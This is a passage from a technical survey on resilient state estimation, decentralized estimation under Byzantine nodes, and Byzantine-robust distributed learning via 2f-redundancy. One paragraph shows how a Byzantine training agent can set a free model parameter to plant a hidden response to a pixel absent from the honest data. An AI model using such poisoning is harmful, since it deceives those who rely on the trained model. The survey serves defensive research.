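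Besides injectivity, a practical estimator needs a way to compute the state from the readings without amplifying small errors too much. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity Reduction for Resilient State Estimation of Uniformly Observable Nonlinear Systems*, build one observer for each sensor. Each observer recovers whatever part of the state its sensor determines, so a corrupted sensor spoils only its own partial estimate. The method then needs a function that recovers the full state from the honest sensors' partial estimates. This function must be Lipschitz, meaning it magnifies errors by at most a fixed factor. This factor corresponds to 1/σ in a linear plant with margin σ.

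Kim and colleagues also show that identifying corrupted sensors requires less than recovering the state. On the track, for instance, a majority vote among three velocity sensors could identify one corrupted sensor, even though their readings can't determine position. Under suitable conditions, an estimator can therefore search small groups of sensors separately. With 35 sensors and up to three attacks, a single search would check 6,545 sets, while separate searches of five groups of seven would check 175 in total.

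Their approach assumes that the state stays in a known bounded region and that the equations can be rewritten in a special form for each sensor. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* instead requires more than 2q sensors and, for every set left after removing up to 2q of them, an observer that is robust to attacks. Without an attack, the observer's error must shrink to zero from any starting guess, and under attack the lasting error must be bounded in terms of the size of the false readings. The paper proves that these conditions are sufficient for recovery but not that they are necessary. Observability guarantees that a suitable observer exists for a linear plant, but for a nonlinear plant the readings may determine the state even though nobody knows how to build an observer that converges to it.

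The paper applies its method to a low-voltage power line that serves N customers. Each customer has an inverter that injects or absorbs reactive power to keep the local voltage within safe limits. A substation at the head of the line monitors the voltages, and false readings could trigger alarms and unnecessary operator interventions. The state is the reactive power from each inverter. The plant is nonlinear because an inverter does not respond to small voltage deviations, responds in proportion to larger ones, and stops increasing its response at its capacity limit.

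The slope of this response always lies between zero and a known maximum. Each observer can therefore be found by solving a linear matrix inequality, a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. If every inequality has a solution, the estimated voltages converge to the true ones whatever the q corrupted sensors report. With ten customers and two corrupted sensors, the two banks contain 45 + 210 = 255 observers. The method also assumes that the substation knows how much power each customer generates and consumes, so it gives no protection if an attacker falsifies those figures.

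The same example shows that the condition is not necessary. If all the inverters respond at the same speed, the substation could simulate the line using only the generation and consumption figures, and the simulation would converge to the true state from any starting guess. Because the simulation would use no voltage readings, an attacker could corrupt every voltage sensor without affecting it.

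## Estimation over a network with no central computer

So far, every estimator has received all the readings in one place. In a large plant, sending every reading to a central computer causes delays and can overload the links, so each of N nodes may have to estimate the whole state from its own sensor and from messages exchanged with its neighbours. Redundant sensors are then not always enough, because an attacker who controls a few well-placed nodes can alter true information before it reaches the other nodes.

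### False readings in an honest network

Mao and Tabuada (2021), in *Decentralized Secure State-Tracking in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider an attacker who can falsify readings while every node still runs its program correctly. They prove that in any connected network with two-way links, every node can track the state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the plant stays detectable after losing any 2q sensors. Detectable means that the remaining readings still determine every part of the state that doesn't decay. A central computer needs the same condition, so doing without one requires no extra sensors.

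The nodes repeatedly exchange values with their neighbours until each has learned a few weighted sums of all the readings, without forwarding every reading. Each node then recovers the state from these sums with a decoder for the central problem. This works for changing readings because honest readings follow a known pattern. On the track, each new reading is twice the last one minus the one before that. If a sensor's readings break this pattern, its node can tell that the sensor is under attack, so only false readings that follow the pattern go undetected.

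Each node must know A and every row of C, and the sampling must be fast. A plant whose state doubles at every step fails Mao and Tabuada's speed condition on any network. Sampling ten times as often cuts the growth to about 7 per cent per step, which meets the condition on a well-connected network. Decoding still takes combinatorial time in the general case.

### Byzantine nodes as bottlenecks

A Byzantine node may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Observers for LTI Systems* (Mitra and Sundaram, 2018) considers two limits on the attacker. A total limit allows at most f Byzantine nodes in the whole network. A local limit allows at most f among the neighbours of any honest node, so a large network may contain many more than f in total.

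A set of nodes is critical if the plant is no longer detectable without that set's readings. A critical set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is critical. Each minimal critical set gets a virtual source node with a link to every node in the set. The virtual source represents the plant, since information about some part of the state can enter the network only through the nodes in that set.

A group of nodes is a cut if removing it leaves some nodes unreachable from the virtual source. Mitra and Sundaram prove that the honest nodes can't all recover the state if a cut can be split into two groups, either of which the attacker could control.

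The nodes beyond such a cut include none of the critical set, because the virtual source has a direct link to every node in that set. Their own sensors therefore miss something: some nonzero starting state z gives zero readings at all of them forever, without decaying to zero. Now compare two runs of the same algorithm:

- The plant starts at 0 and the nodes in L are honest. The nodes in M are Byzantine and send what they would send as honest nodes in the other run.
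- The plant starts at z and the nodes in M are honest. The nodes in L are Byzantine and send what they would send as honest nodes in the other run.

In both runs, the nodes beyond the cut read zero and receive the same messages, so they compute the same estimates, which must be wrong in at least one of the runs.

The attacker can compute the two attacks one step at a time, even though each attack copies the other run. The first honest messages in each run depend only on the starting values and readings. Once the attacker has these, it can simulate the second messages, and so on. This requires a deterministic algorithm, and the theorem also assumes that all nodes share a clock.

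### Ten nodes and two modes

Mitra and Sundaram give an example with ten nodes and a state made of two modes, one for each eigenvalue of A. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 can each determine the first mode, and nodes 8, 9 and 10 can each determine the second. Nodes 4 to 7 can determine neither and lie between the two groups. The minimal critical sets are {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10}.

Removing nodes 4 to 7 cuts nodes 8, 9 and 10 off from the virtual source of the first mode. The removed nodes split into the pairs {4, 5} and {6, 7}, and no node outside a pair receives messages from both of its members. The attacker may therefore control either pair under a local limit of f = 1. Suppose the first mode is constant, with a value of either 0 or 5.

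| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the first mode | 0 | 5 |
| Byzantine nodes | 6 and 7 | 4 and 5 |
| Nodes 4 and 5 act as if the value were | 0 | 0 |
| Nodes 6 and 7 act as if the value were | 5 | 5 |

Nodes 8, 9 and 10 can't tell the two runs apart. A central computer with a direct link to every node could, because the sensors at nodes 4 to 7 provide no information about either mode. The attack works only because nodes 4 to 7 relay other nodes' information.

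Under a total limit, the same four nodes make recovery impossible for f = 2. The shortage of sensors also makes it impossible, because nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a cut (removing them isolates the virtual source) that can be split into groups of two and one. In general, every minimal critical set must contain at least 2f + 1 nodes. For f = 1 under the total limit, the example has no cut that the attacker can exploit.

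Mitra and Sundaram also state the total-limit condition for a single node that can't determine the state alone. After any 2f other nodes are removed, the plant must be detectable from the node's own readings and those of all nodes that still have a path to it. If every node has a direct link to every other, removing 2f nodes doesn't cut off any of the rest, so the plant must stay detectable after losing any 2f sensors, as with a central computer.

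These conditions are necessary, but Mitra and Sundaram leave open whether they are sufficient. They also know of no efficient way to find the smallest cut of this kind, mainly because a plant can have so many minimal critical sets.

### Discarding the extreme estimates

Their algorithm handles each mode separately:

1. Every node writes the state in coordinates that separate the modes, which requires knowing only A.
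2. The nodes that can determine a mode from their own readings are its sources. Each source estimates the mode with an ordinary Luenberger observer and ignores its neighbours.
3. Every other node receives estimates of the mode from a fixed list of at least 2f + 1 neighbours. For each number in the mode, it sorts the estimates, discards the f highest and f lowest, and averages the rest.
4. It multiplies the result by the mode's part of A to predict the next value.

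The nodes create the lists beforehand. The sources send out a signal, and every other node waits until it receives it from 2f + 1 neighbours. The node then records those neighbours as its list and passes the signal on. Apart from any Byzantine neighbours, its list therefore contains only neighbours that had the signal before it did.

At most f of the estimates a node receives are false. If a false one is not discarded, some honest estimate is at least as high and another is at least as low. The average therefore lies within the range of the honest estimates. The sources' errors tend to zero, so the errors of the nodes that receive their estimates do too, and so on through the network. Because no honest node's estimate feeds back into itself, errors can't circulate and grow, even if the mode is growing.

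Mitra and Sundaram tested the algorithm on a network of seven nodes. The state is a single number that starts at 0.5 and doubles at every step. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 measure it, nodes 4, 5 and 6 receive values from those three, and node 7 receives the signal last. Node 1 is Byzantine and always reports 0.001. After ten steps the state is 512, and once the observers have converged, node 4 receives 0.001, 512 and 512. A plain average would predict 683 for the next step instead of 1,024, and its error would keep doubling. Discarding the highest and lowest values leaves 512, which gives the correct prediction. In the simulation, estimates from a weighted average that discarded nothing diverged at nodes 4 to 7, while the algorithm recovered the state.

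### Strong robustness and how to check it

The algorithm needs enough links for the signal to reach every node. Mitra and Sundaram call a network strongly r-robust with respect to a mode's sources if every nonempty group of other nodes contains a node with at least r neighbours outside the group. If the Byzantine nodes follow the rules during set-up, the algorithm works under the local limit if and only if the network is strongly (2f + 1)-robust for every mode that doesn't decay and that some nodes can't determine alone. If the Byzantine nodes may also disrupt the set-up, strong (3f + 1)-robustness is enough, because the extra f neighbours make up for Byzantine nodes that withhold the signal.

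Suppose each sensor on the track has its own node. Only the position nodes 1, 2 and 3 can determine the single mode. If all three send messages to nodes 4 and 5, the network is strongly 3-robust and withstands one Byzantine node during estimation. It can't be strongly 4-robust, because the group {4, 5} has only three nodes outside it. The engineer would need a fourth position sensor for a guarantee that also covers the set-up.

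To check strong r-robustness, a program simulates the signal. It marks the sources as active, then keeps activating any node with at least r active neighbours until nothing changes. Mathematicians call this bootstrap percolation. If some nodes stay inactive, none of them has r neighbours outside their group, so the network fails the test. If a group violates the definition, no node in it can be the first to become active, so the whole group stays inactive. For n state variables, N nodes and E links, the check takes time at most proportional to nNE.

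This check takes polynomial time, while checking sparse observability is coNP-complete in general. The algorithm's condition is stricter but simpler because, like the test for eigenvalue observability, it counts only the nodes that can determine a mode on their own, and leaves out what several nodes could determine together. The fixed set of sources also makes the check easier. When nodes must agree on a value without known sources, they need ordinary r-robustness, which requires checking every pair of disjoint groups and is also coNP-complete.

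Engineers can expand a strongly r-robust network by adding nodes that each listen to at least r existing ones. In networks with random links, more links per node mean that fewer sources are needed. For example, with 1,000 nodes, about 20 neighbours per node and r = 4, Mitra and Sundaram's formula for large networks suggests placing sensors for each mode at more than 25 randomly chosen nodes.

### What the algorithm gives up

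This algorithm counts only single nodes as sources, which excludes some plants that a central computer can handle. In the earlier example of five sensors and an object at rest in a plane, a central computer can correct one attack. But no sensor determines the position alone, so this algorithm has no sources even if every node is linked to every other. The loss is milder in the track example, where nodes 4 and 5 can't use their own velocity readings for the mode.

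The algorithm may also need more links than the problem requires. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 each measure the same constant number. Node 4 receives messages from node 1, node 5 from node 2 and node 6 from node 3, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 all exchange messages with one another. If at most one node in the network is Byzantine, no cut allows the attack described earlier, but the signal never spreads because nodes 4, 5 and 6 each receive it directly from only one source. If nodes relay messages, node 4 gets node 1's value directly, node 2's through node 5 and node 3's through node 6. One Byzantine node can corrupt only one of these three routes, so a majority vote gives the true value.

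Discarding estimates also wastes information from honest nodes. With noisy sensors and no attack, a node could be more accurate if it used all its neighbours' estimates. Mitra and Sundaram show that the error stays bounded on average in this case, but they don't choose the weights to reduce the noise.

### Sparser and changing networks

Relaying can replace missing links in related problems. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the network for nodes to agree on a common value when they can relay messages over several links. One example network fails the condition with direct messages only but meets it when messages can travel two links. Trusted nodes can also make up for missing links. In Mitra and colleagues' work on protected nodes, a node with a trusted neighbour can update its estimate from trusted neighbours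 alone, so it doesn't need 2f + 1 neighbours.

If nodes and links can fail but never send false data, much sparser networks are enough. *On the Design of Resilient Distributed Single Time-Scale Estimators* (2025) considers networks that stay connected after losing q nodes or links. When there are no failures or false data, *Distributed Observer Design for Discrete-Time LTI Systems via Jordan Canonical Form* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for its two estimation methods.

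Recent work on learning agents has looked for other network conditions that are easy to check. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) introduces a form of network redundancy that a program can verify efficiently, whereas earlier methods relied on (2f + 1)-robustness. This condition is easier to check but requires more links, because the networks the paper constructs are at least (3f + 1)-robust. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of redundancy against attackers who falsify messages on the links.

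In a changing network, a node can make up for intermittent links by storing an old estimate and using A to bring it up to date. *Secure Distributed State Estimation of an LTI system over Time-varying Networks* (Mitra and Sundaram, 2018) uses memory in this setting and requires certain patterns of communication to occur within every interval of bounded length. *Resilient Distributed State Estimation with Mobile Agents* (Mitra, Richards and colleagues) considers moving nodes, which can also be temporarily unable to measure the plant.

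Two papers on related optimisation problems also allow for interrupted communication. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) combines Byzantine agents with attacks that block messages. It notes that even without blocking, the agents can't find the exact optimum unless their cost functions are redundant. *Byzantine-robust distributed vertical learning over time-varying networks* (2026) bounds the remaining error.

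### Limiting each sensor's influence

Another approach keeps every reading but limits how far each one can move an estimate. *Resilient Distributed Estimation* (2017) did this for a constant unknown, and He, Ren and colleagues extended it to changing states with bounded noise in *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (2020). Their attacker can falsify up to q readings at each step and may choose different sensors every time, but all nodes compute and communicate honestly.

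Each node predicts its next reading and corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference. If the difference exceeds a limit β, the node treats it as β. The nodes then average their estimates with their neighbours' one or more times before the next reading. A smaller β limits the attacker's influence but also slows correction by honest sensors.

Scale each sensor's row c_i to length 1. Let λ₀ be the lowest value that the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices c_iᵀc_i can take when any q sensors are left out. For plants in which A lengthens a vector only slightly per step, He and colleagues prove that suitable settings satisfy their condition for a bounded error if and only if

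λ₀ > q.

Suppose the error is large, the noise is negligible and A doesn't lengthen the error. In the analysis by He and colleagues, the honest sensors then reduce the bound on the error by about λ₀β/N per step, and the attacked ones raise it by at most qβ/N. For the bound to be sure to shrink, the reduction must be larger than the maximum increase.

The condition implies one-step 2q-sparse observability, meaning that readings from a single moment still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. The converse holds if every pair of sensors measures either the same direction of the state or perpendicular directions. Ordinary 2q-sparse observability is weaker because it allows the state to be determined from readings taken over time as the plant moves. The track with q = 1 meets only the ordinary condition, as the earlier one-step example shows. Its λ₀ is 1, which is not greater than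 q, but a third velocity sensor would raise it to 2.

He and colleagues simulated 30 sensors, 18 of which measured the first state variable and 12 the second. In that case λ₀ = 12 - q, so their theorem covers at most five attacked sensors. Their main comparison had six attacked sensors, but only two of these measured the second variable, so the attack was milder than the worst case. Their filter's error stayed bounded, while the error of Mitra and Sundaram's algorithm diverged. This doesn't show that either method is better in general, because they make different assumptions. Their filter works on any connected network but assumes that all messages are honest, whereas Mitra and Sundaram's algorithm allows false messages but requires strong robustness.

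If the set of attacked sensors is fixed, the filter can also detect attacks. If a sensor's reading differs from the prediction by more than noise and the largest possible estimation error could explain, that sensor must be under attack. The nodes then stop using it, which lowers the error bound and makes further attacks easier to detect. Without noise, the error tends to zero if the nodes detect all q attacked sensors and a further stability condition holds. An attacker can stay undetected by keeping every false reading close enough to the prediction, but the error remains bounded.

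### Solving linear equations together

If the unknown never changes, estimation means solving linear equations. Zhu, Velasquez and Liu (2023), in *A Resilient Distributed Algorithm for Solving Linear Equations*, give each agent some of the equations in a system with d unknowns (d is not the security index here). Up to f neighbours of each agent may be Byzantine. The agents look for a least-squares solution, and no agent needs enough equations to find it alone.

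At each step, an agent uses its neighbours' estimates to compute a point in the convex hull of the honest neighbours' estimates, the smallest convex region that contains them. It averages this point with its own estimate, then moves to the nearest least-squares solution of its own equations. The agents' estimates approach a common solution exponentially fast if the equations and the network are both redundant enough. Every sufficiently large group of agents must have equations with the same set of solutions. If any f agents are removed, along with any df incoming links at each remaining agent, some agent must still have a path to all the others.

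An agent needs at least (d + 1)f + 1 neighbours, or 12 for ten unknowns and f = 1. Mitra and Sundaram's algorithm needs only 2f + 1 because it sorts one coordinate at a time, but this can produce a point outside the convex hull of the honest estimates. For example, if the honest estimates are (1,0) and (0,1), it can produce (0,0), which is not on the line between them. This is harmless when all the honest estimates on a node's list approach the truth, as they do in that algorithm. Here, by contrast, the agents start with only partial information, and the convergence proof requires the point to stay inside the convex hull.

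For an object at rest in a plane with f = 1, the conditions of Zhu and colleagues require at least six agents, even if all are linked to one another, and any three of them must determine the position. A central computer needs only four sensors, any two of which determine the position.

*Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024) says that network requirements typically grow with the number of unknowns. It offers two methods for a related optimisation problem. One guarantees that the agents agree but requires a ((2d + 1)f + 1)-robust network, while the other requires only (2f + 1)-robustness but doesn't guarantee agreement. Lei, Wen and Zhao (2025), in *Resilient Distributed Static State Estimation for Sensor Networks Against Location-Varying Cyberattacks*, argue that even sorting one number at a time scales poorly when there are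 many unknowns. They use the signs and absolute values of differences instead, and they allow the set of attacked nodes to change.

For static problems, *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) gives an exact condition that combines measurements and links. Each agent has a cost function, such as the squared error in its equations. The condition concerns the networks left after removing up to f agents and then up to f incoming links at each remaining agent. In these networks, some groups of agents may receive no messages from outside. Under the paper's assumptions on the costs, the honest agents can find the right solution if and only if every such group still determines that solution by itself. If every agent is linked to every other, the smallest of these groups has N - 2f members, so the condition becomes 2f-redundancy of the agents' costs.

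## The same condition for learning agents: 2f-redundancy

A model is often trained on many computers, each with data the others can't see. In the simplest arrangement, N agents send reports to a trusted server, which chooses the model's parameters. Up to f agents are Byzantine, meaning they may report anything. The server is given f but not which agents are Byzantine, just as an estimator is given q but not which sensors are corrupted.

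### From sensors to agents

For linear regression the correspondence is exact. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression*, give each agent i a data matrix X_i, whose rows are its data points, and a vector of responses Y_i. For every honest agent, Y_i = X_i w, where w is a vector of d unknown parameters. (From here on, d is the number of parameters, not the security index.)

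| Secure state estimation | Distributed linear regression |
|---|---|
| State x with n numbers | Parameter vector w with d numbers |
| p sensors, at most q corrupted | N agents, at most f Byzantine |
| Sensor i's rows O_i in the stacked observability matrix | Agent i's data matrix X_i |
| Honest readings Y_i = O_i x | Honest responses Y_i = X_i w |
| Attack on a sensor | False report from an agent |

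Gupta and Vaidya describe secure state estimation as a special case of this regression problem. The readings that one sensor collects over a window become the data points of one agent.

An engineer knows A and C, so a corrupted sensor can falsify only its readings. A Byzantine agent can also invent its data points. Exact recovery still requires the same condition, because the proofs rely only on agents that are honest under both of two competing explanations of the reports, but the condition is harder to check. If every set of N - 2f reported data matrices has rank d when stacked, so does every set of N - 2f honest ones, since the test includes them. But a Byzantine agent may be able to make the test fail by reporting a matrix of zeros, and the server then can't determine whether the honest data meet the condition.

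### The theorem

In general, each agent has a cost function Q_i(w), which measures how badly the parameters w fit its data. In regression, this is half the squared length of Y_i - X_i w. The usual goal is to minimise the total cost of the honest agents. The server can't minimise the total cost of all N agents, because a Byzantine agent need never reveal its true cost.

Even this is impossible in general, as Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization-Part II*, recall from the first part of their work. In 2019, Gupta and Vaidya still listed as an open problem how much the honest agents' costs must have in common. Their *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) showed that, for convex, differentiable costs and N > 2f, some algorithm always achieves the goal if and only if the agents have 2f-redundancy: any N - 2f agents have at least one minimiser in common, and every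 such group has the same set of common minimisers.

*Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* gives an equivalent form of 2f-redundancy, in which some point w minimises every agent's cost, and any point that is not a common minimiser fails to minimise the costs of at least 2f + 1 agents. This resembles the condition in the sensor problem that more than 2q sensors must respond to every nonzero difference in state.

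### Why redundancy is necessary and sufficient

The proof of necessity begins by showing that a single w must minimise every agent's cost. It compares a run in which every agent is honest with one in which agent i is Byzantine but sends exactly the same reports. The server receives the same reports in both runs, so it returns the same w. This w must minimise the total cost of all the agents and also the total without agent i. Since the costs are differentiable, both totals have zero gradient (the vector of slopes) at w, and so does their difference, Q_i. Since Q_i is convex, w minimises it. The same argument shows that w minimises every other agent's cost.

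Noiseless sensors meet this requirement automatically because the true state fits every honest reading, but learning agents often don't meet it. For example, suppose a group wants to meet at the point that minimizes the sum of their squared travel distances, which is the average of their home locations. Each person prefers a different place, so a single false address moves the result, and no server can fully correct for it.

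Agreement alone isn't enough. Suppose some group R of N - 2f agents has a common minimiser v that doesn't minimise the cost of some agent outside the group. Split the other 2f agents into groups L and M of f agents each, with that agent in L, and compare two runs:

- The agents in R and L are honest. The agents in M are Byzantine and report costs whose only minimiser is v.
- The agents in R and M are honest, and the costs that M reports are its true ones. The agents in L are Byzantine and report the same costs as in the first run.

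The server receives identical reports in both runs. But v doesn't minimise the honest total in the first run and is its only minimiser in the second, so the server must be wrong in one of them. This is the argument used for sensors, with costs in place of readings. It assumes that the server can't rule out either run in advance, since a server given the answer beforehand would need no redundancy.

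To prove sufficiency, Gupta and Vaidya let the server collect every agent's full cost function. The server then searches for a group of N - f agents and a point w such that w minimises the total cost of every subgroup of N - 2f agents within the group. The search always succeeds, because any N - f honest agents form such a group. Any group the server finds has at least N - 2f honest members. The point w minimises their total cost, so by redundancy it also minimises the total cost of all honest agents. This half of the proof doesn't need convex or differentiable costs.

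The search has the same structure as the two banks of observers described earlier and is just as slow. Sending a full cost function may also mean sending all of an agent's data. Practical training methods therefore exchange gradients instead and use gradient filters, which need stronger assumptions.

### A regression with five agents

Suppose five agents each hold one data point for a model with two parameters, w, and f = 1. Agents 1, 2 and 3 have the row (1,0), agent 4 has (0,1) and agent 5 has (1,1). The five rows have rank 2, so honest responses would determine w. But the responses (0,0,0,1,0) are ambiguous, as the same readings were for the vehicle at a single time step. Either w = (0,0) and agent 4 is Byzantine, or w = (0,1) and agent 5 is. The other three agents can't settle which, because their rows have only rank 1. If agent 4 reports t instead of 1, the second explanation becomes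 w = (0,t), so the error from choosing the wrong explanation has no upper limit.

Each agent's minimisers form a line in the plane of possible parameters. Agents 1, 2 and 3 share the line w₁ = 0. Every point on it is a minimiser for all three, so at most two agents can rule it out. With f = 1, at least three agents must rule out each wrong point.

The vehicle's motion resolved the ambiguity one step later. Nothing moves here, so the agents need different data. Suppose agents 2 and 3 have the rows (1,-1) and (1,2) instead. No two of the five lines are now parallel, so any two meet only at the true w. Every wrong point therefore lies on at most one line and is inconsistent with the data of at least four agents. If the responses are again (0,0,0,1,0), w = (0,1) contradicts the responses of agents 2, 3 and 5, while w = (0,0) contradicts only agent 4's response.

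Replacing one repeated row would have been enough to correct one false report. The second replacement raises the number of objecting agents from three to four, so the server can detect false reports from three agents instead of two.

Gupta and Vaidya test a similar regression with six agents, each with one row. Any two rows determine both parameters, so an exhaustive search could tolerate two Byzantine agents. They propose a much faster gradient method, but its guarantee covers only one Byzantine agent.

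### Is 2f-redundancy the same as 2f-sparse observability?

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, write that the two properties are equivalent when the observations are linear in the state. This is true if and only if the agents' combined data determine the parameters.

In regression without noise, the minimisers for a group of agents are the true w plus any vector in the kernel of the group's stacked data matrix. So 2f-redundancy requires this kernel, and therefore the rank, to stay the same when any 2f agents are removed. 2f-sparse observability requires the rank to be d after every such removal, so it is equivalent to 2f-redundancy plus the condition that the stacked matrix for all the agents has rank d.

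The two conditions differ when every agent ignores the same parameter. If all five agents have the row (1,0), any three have the same minimisers as all five, namely every point with the correct first parameter. The system therefore has 2f-redundancy for f = 1, and a majority vote gives the first parameter. But the rank is 1, so the system fails the sparse observability condition even with no attack. The theorem for learning agents guarantees only some minimiser of the honest cost, whereas an estimator has to return the state itself.

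The free parameter may matter when someone uses the model. Suppose it is the weight on a pixel that is black in every honest agent's training images. A Byzantine agent can report the row (0,1) with the response 100. The point whose first parameter is correct and whose second is 100 then passes the exhaustive server's test, because it minimises the cost of every honest agent and of the Byzantine agent. The server may return this point and still meet its guarantee exactly. The model then predicts correctly on images like the training data, but the attacker has chosen how it responds when that pixel is lit.

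Gupta and Vaidya describe sparse observability as a special case of 2f-redundancy and say their theorem extends the sensor result to nonlinear observations. Their sufficiency proof covers nonlinear observations, but their necessity proof assumes convex costs, and the squared errors of nonlinear observations are often not convex. The necessary condition for recovering the state follows instead from the earlier injectivity argument for nonlinear plants.

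### When the honest agents nearly agree

Noise usually prevents exact agreement, so Liu and colleagues define (2f,ε)-redundancy. It requires that, for any N - f agents and any subgroup of at least N - 2f of them, every minimiser of either group's total cost is within ε of a minimiser of the other's. With ε = 0 this is 2f-redundancy.

They require the server to output a point within a given distance of the best w for every group of N - f honest agents. The requirement covers every such group, rather than only the group of all honest agents, because the server can't determine whether there are f Byzantine agents or fewer. They prove that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε only with (2f,ε)-redundancy, and that (2f,ε)-redundancy is enough to guarantee an error of at most 2ε.

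For example, suppose five agents each have a cost equal to the squared distance between a single parameter and the agent's own value. The parameter value that minimizes a group's total cost is the average of its members' values. If the true values are 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, removing one agent from a group of four moves the average by at most 0.075, so ε = 0.075 for f = 1.

Suppose the agent with 10.1 is Byzantine and reports 9.6. The server receives 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.2. If 9.6 is false, the honest average is 9.975. If 10.2 is false, it is 9.825. These averages differ by 0.15, so no answer can be closer than 0.075 to both. The necessity proof constructs the same ambiguity in the general case. It starts with a group whose minimiser moves by more than ε when some members are removed, and has the Byzantine agents imitate an equal movement in the opposite direction.

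The algorithm behind the second result chooses among groups of N - f agents, as the two banks of observers do. It scores each group by the largest distance between the group's minimiser and those of its subgroups of N - 2f agents, and picks the group with the lowest score. An honest group scores at most ε, so the chosen group does too. The chosen group shares at least N - 2f honest agents with any honest group of N - f. Its minimiser is within ε of a minimiser for those shared agents, which is within ε of a minimiser for the honest group, so the total distance is at most 2ε.

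In the example, the group without 9.6 and the group without 10.2 tie with a score of 0.075. The algorithm returns 9.975 or 9.825, and the wrong choice is off by 0.15, exactly 2ε. The midpoint, 9.9, would be off by only 0.075 in either case. So this algorithm's error can reach 2ε, though the example doesn't show that the same is true of every algorithm. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) summarises the result by calling (2f,ε)-redundancy necessary and sufficient, which leaves out the gap between ε and 2ε.

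For noisy regression, ε depends on the margin in the same way as the error of a state estimate does. Let σ be this margin, computed from the agents' data matrices for a budget of f, and let ν bound the length of the combined noise in the responses of any N - f agents. A least-squares fit to any group of at least N - 2f honest agents is then within ν/σ of the true w. So ε is at most 2ν/σ, and the algorithm's error is at most 4ν/σ. If the rank condition fails, as in the first version of the five-agent regression, σ is zero and these formulas give no finite bound.

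*Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2022) extends the definition to slow agents. If the server waits for only N - r replies, the smaller groups shrink to N - 2f - r agents, and the theory requires N > 2f + r. Any set of cost functions on a bounded region satisfies the condition for some ε, but that ε grows with both f and r, so waiting for fewer agents saves time but weakens the guarantee.

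When messages have no deadline, an agent can't wait to hear from everyone, because the f Byzantine agents may never send anything. It has to proceed without up to f messages, so r = f and the groups have N - 3f agents. This agrees with *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy*, which states that asynchronous agents need 3f-redundancy, meaning each wrong point must be ruled out by at least 3f + 1 agents.

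### Where redundancy comes from

The easiest way to get 2f-redundancy is for every agent to have the same data distribution. If an agent's cost is its expected loss, the average penalty for the model's errors over that distribution, then all agents have the same cost function and any one honest agent could find the answer alone. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that redundancy then holds trivially. It can also hold when the distributions differ, as long as the data of any N - 2f honest agents are enough to solve the problem. The repaired regression is an example, since its five agents all have different rows.

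In practice, an agent can't compute its expected loss, so it averages the loss over a finite sample. Two samples from the same distribution almost never have exactly the same minimiser. For example, the values 9.8 to 10.2 could be five sample averages of one quantity. Exact redundancy then fails even though the agents have identical distributions.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that no algorithm can avoid the resulting error. Suppose each of N agents has s samples from a Gaussian distribution with d dimensions, and each agent is Byzantine with probability α. With constant probability, any estimate of the mean has an error of at least the order of

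α/√s + √(d/(Ns)).

The second term would remain without Byzantine agents, because even Ns honest samples determine the mean only approximately. The first term is the error added by the attack, and it doesn't depend on the number of agents. It arises because honest agents' reports differ from each other, which makes false reports within that range hard to detect. More samples per agent reduce these differences. With α = 0.1 and 100 samples per agent, the first term is about 0.01, ignoring constants, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 10,000 samples per agent.

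If the honest distributions differ, more data may not help at all. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) measures the differences between honest agents' gradients by two numbers: G bounds a part that can remain even where the average gradient is zero, and B a part that grows with the average gradient. The smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee increases with these differences and with the fraction of Byzantine agents. No useful guarantee is possible for every problem of this kind unless

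f/N ≤ 1/(B² + 2).

The limit is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1, and one sixth for B = 2. A simple majority of honest agents is therefore not enough when their data differ too much.

A designer can also create redundancy by copying work. For two cost functions and f = 1, Su and Vaidya propose distributing the functions with a repetition code. If three agents receive each function, at most one of the three can be Byzantine, and the server can recover the function by majority vote. It then minimises the sum of the recovered functions, even if they have no minimiser in common. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the server knows which agents are supposed to hold copies and can rule out some of the runs in the proof. But copying multiplies the work by 2f + 1, and each data set must be shared with several agents, which may defeat the purpose of keeping the data separate.

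### What remains without redundancy

When the costs have little in common, the server can aim for a weaker goal. Gupta and Vaidya call an algorithm (u,f)-weak resilient if, after leaving out at most u honest agents, the total cost of the rest at its output w is no higher than the minimum total cost over all honest agents. For nonnegative costs, they achieve this with u = f whenever N > 2f.

Their server first discards any agent whose reported cost is negative or has no finite minimum, reducing N and f by one each time. It then minimises the total cost of each group of N - f agents and returns the minimiser for the group with the lowest minimum. That minimum is no higher than the minimum for an honest group of N - f agents, which is no higher than the minimum for all honest agents. Because the Byzantine agents in the chosen group have nonnegative costs, the total cost of its honest agents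 at the returned point is also no higher than the minimum for all honest agents. The chosen group leaves out at most f honest agents.

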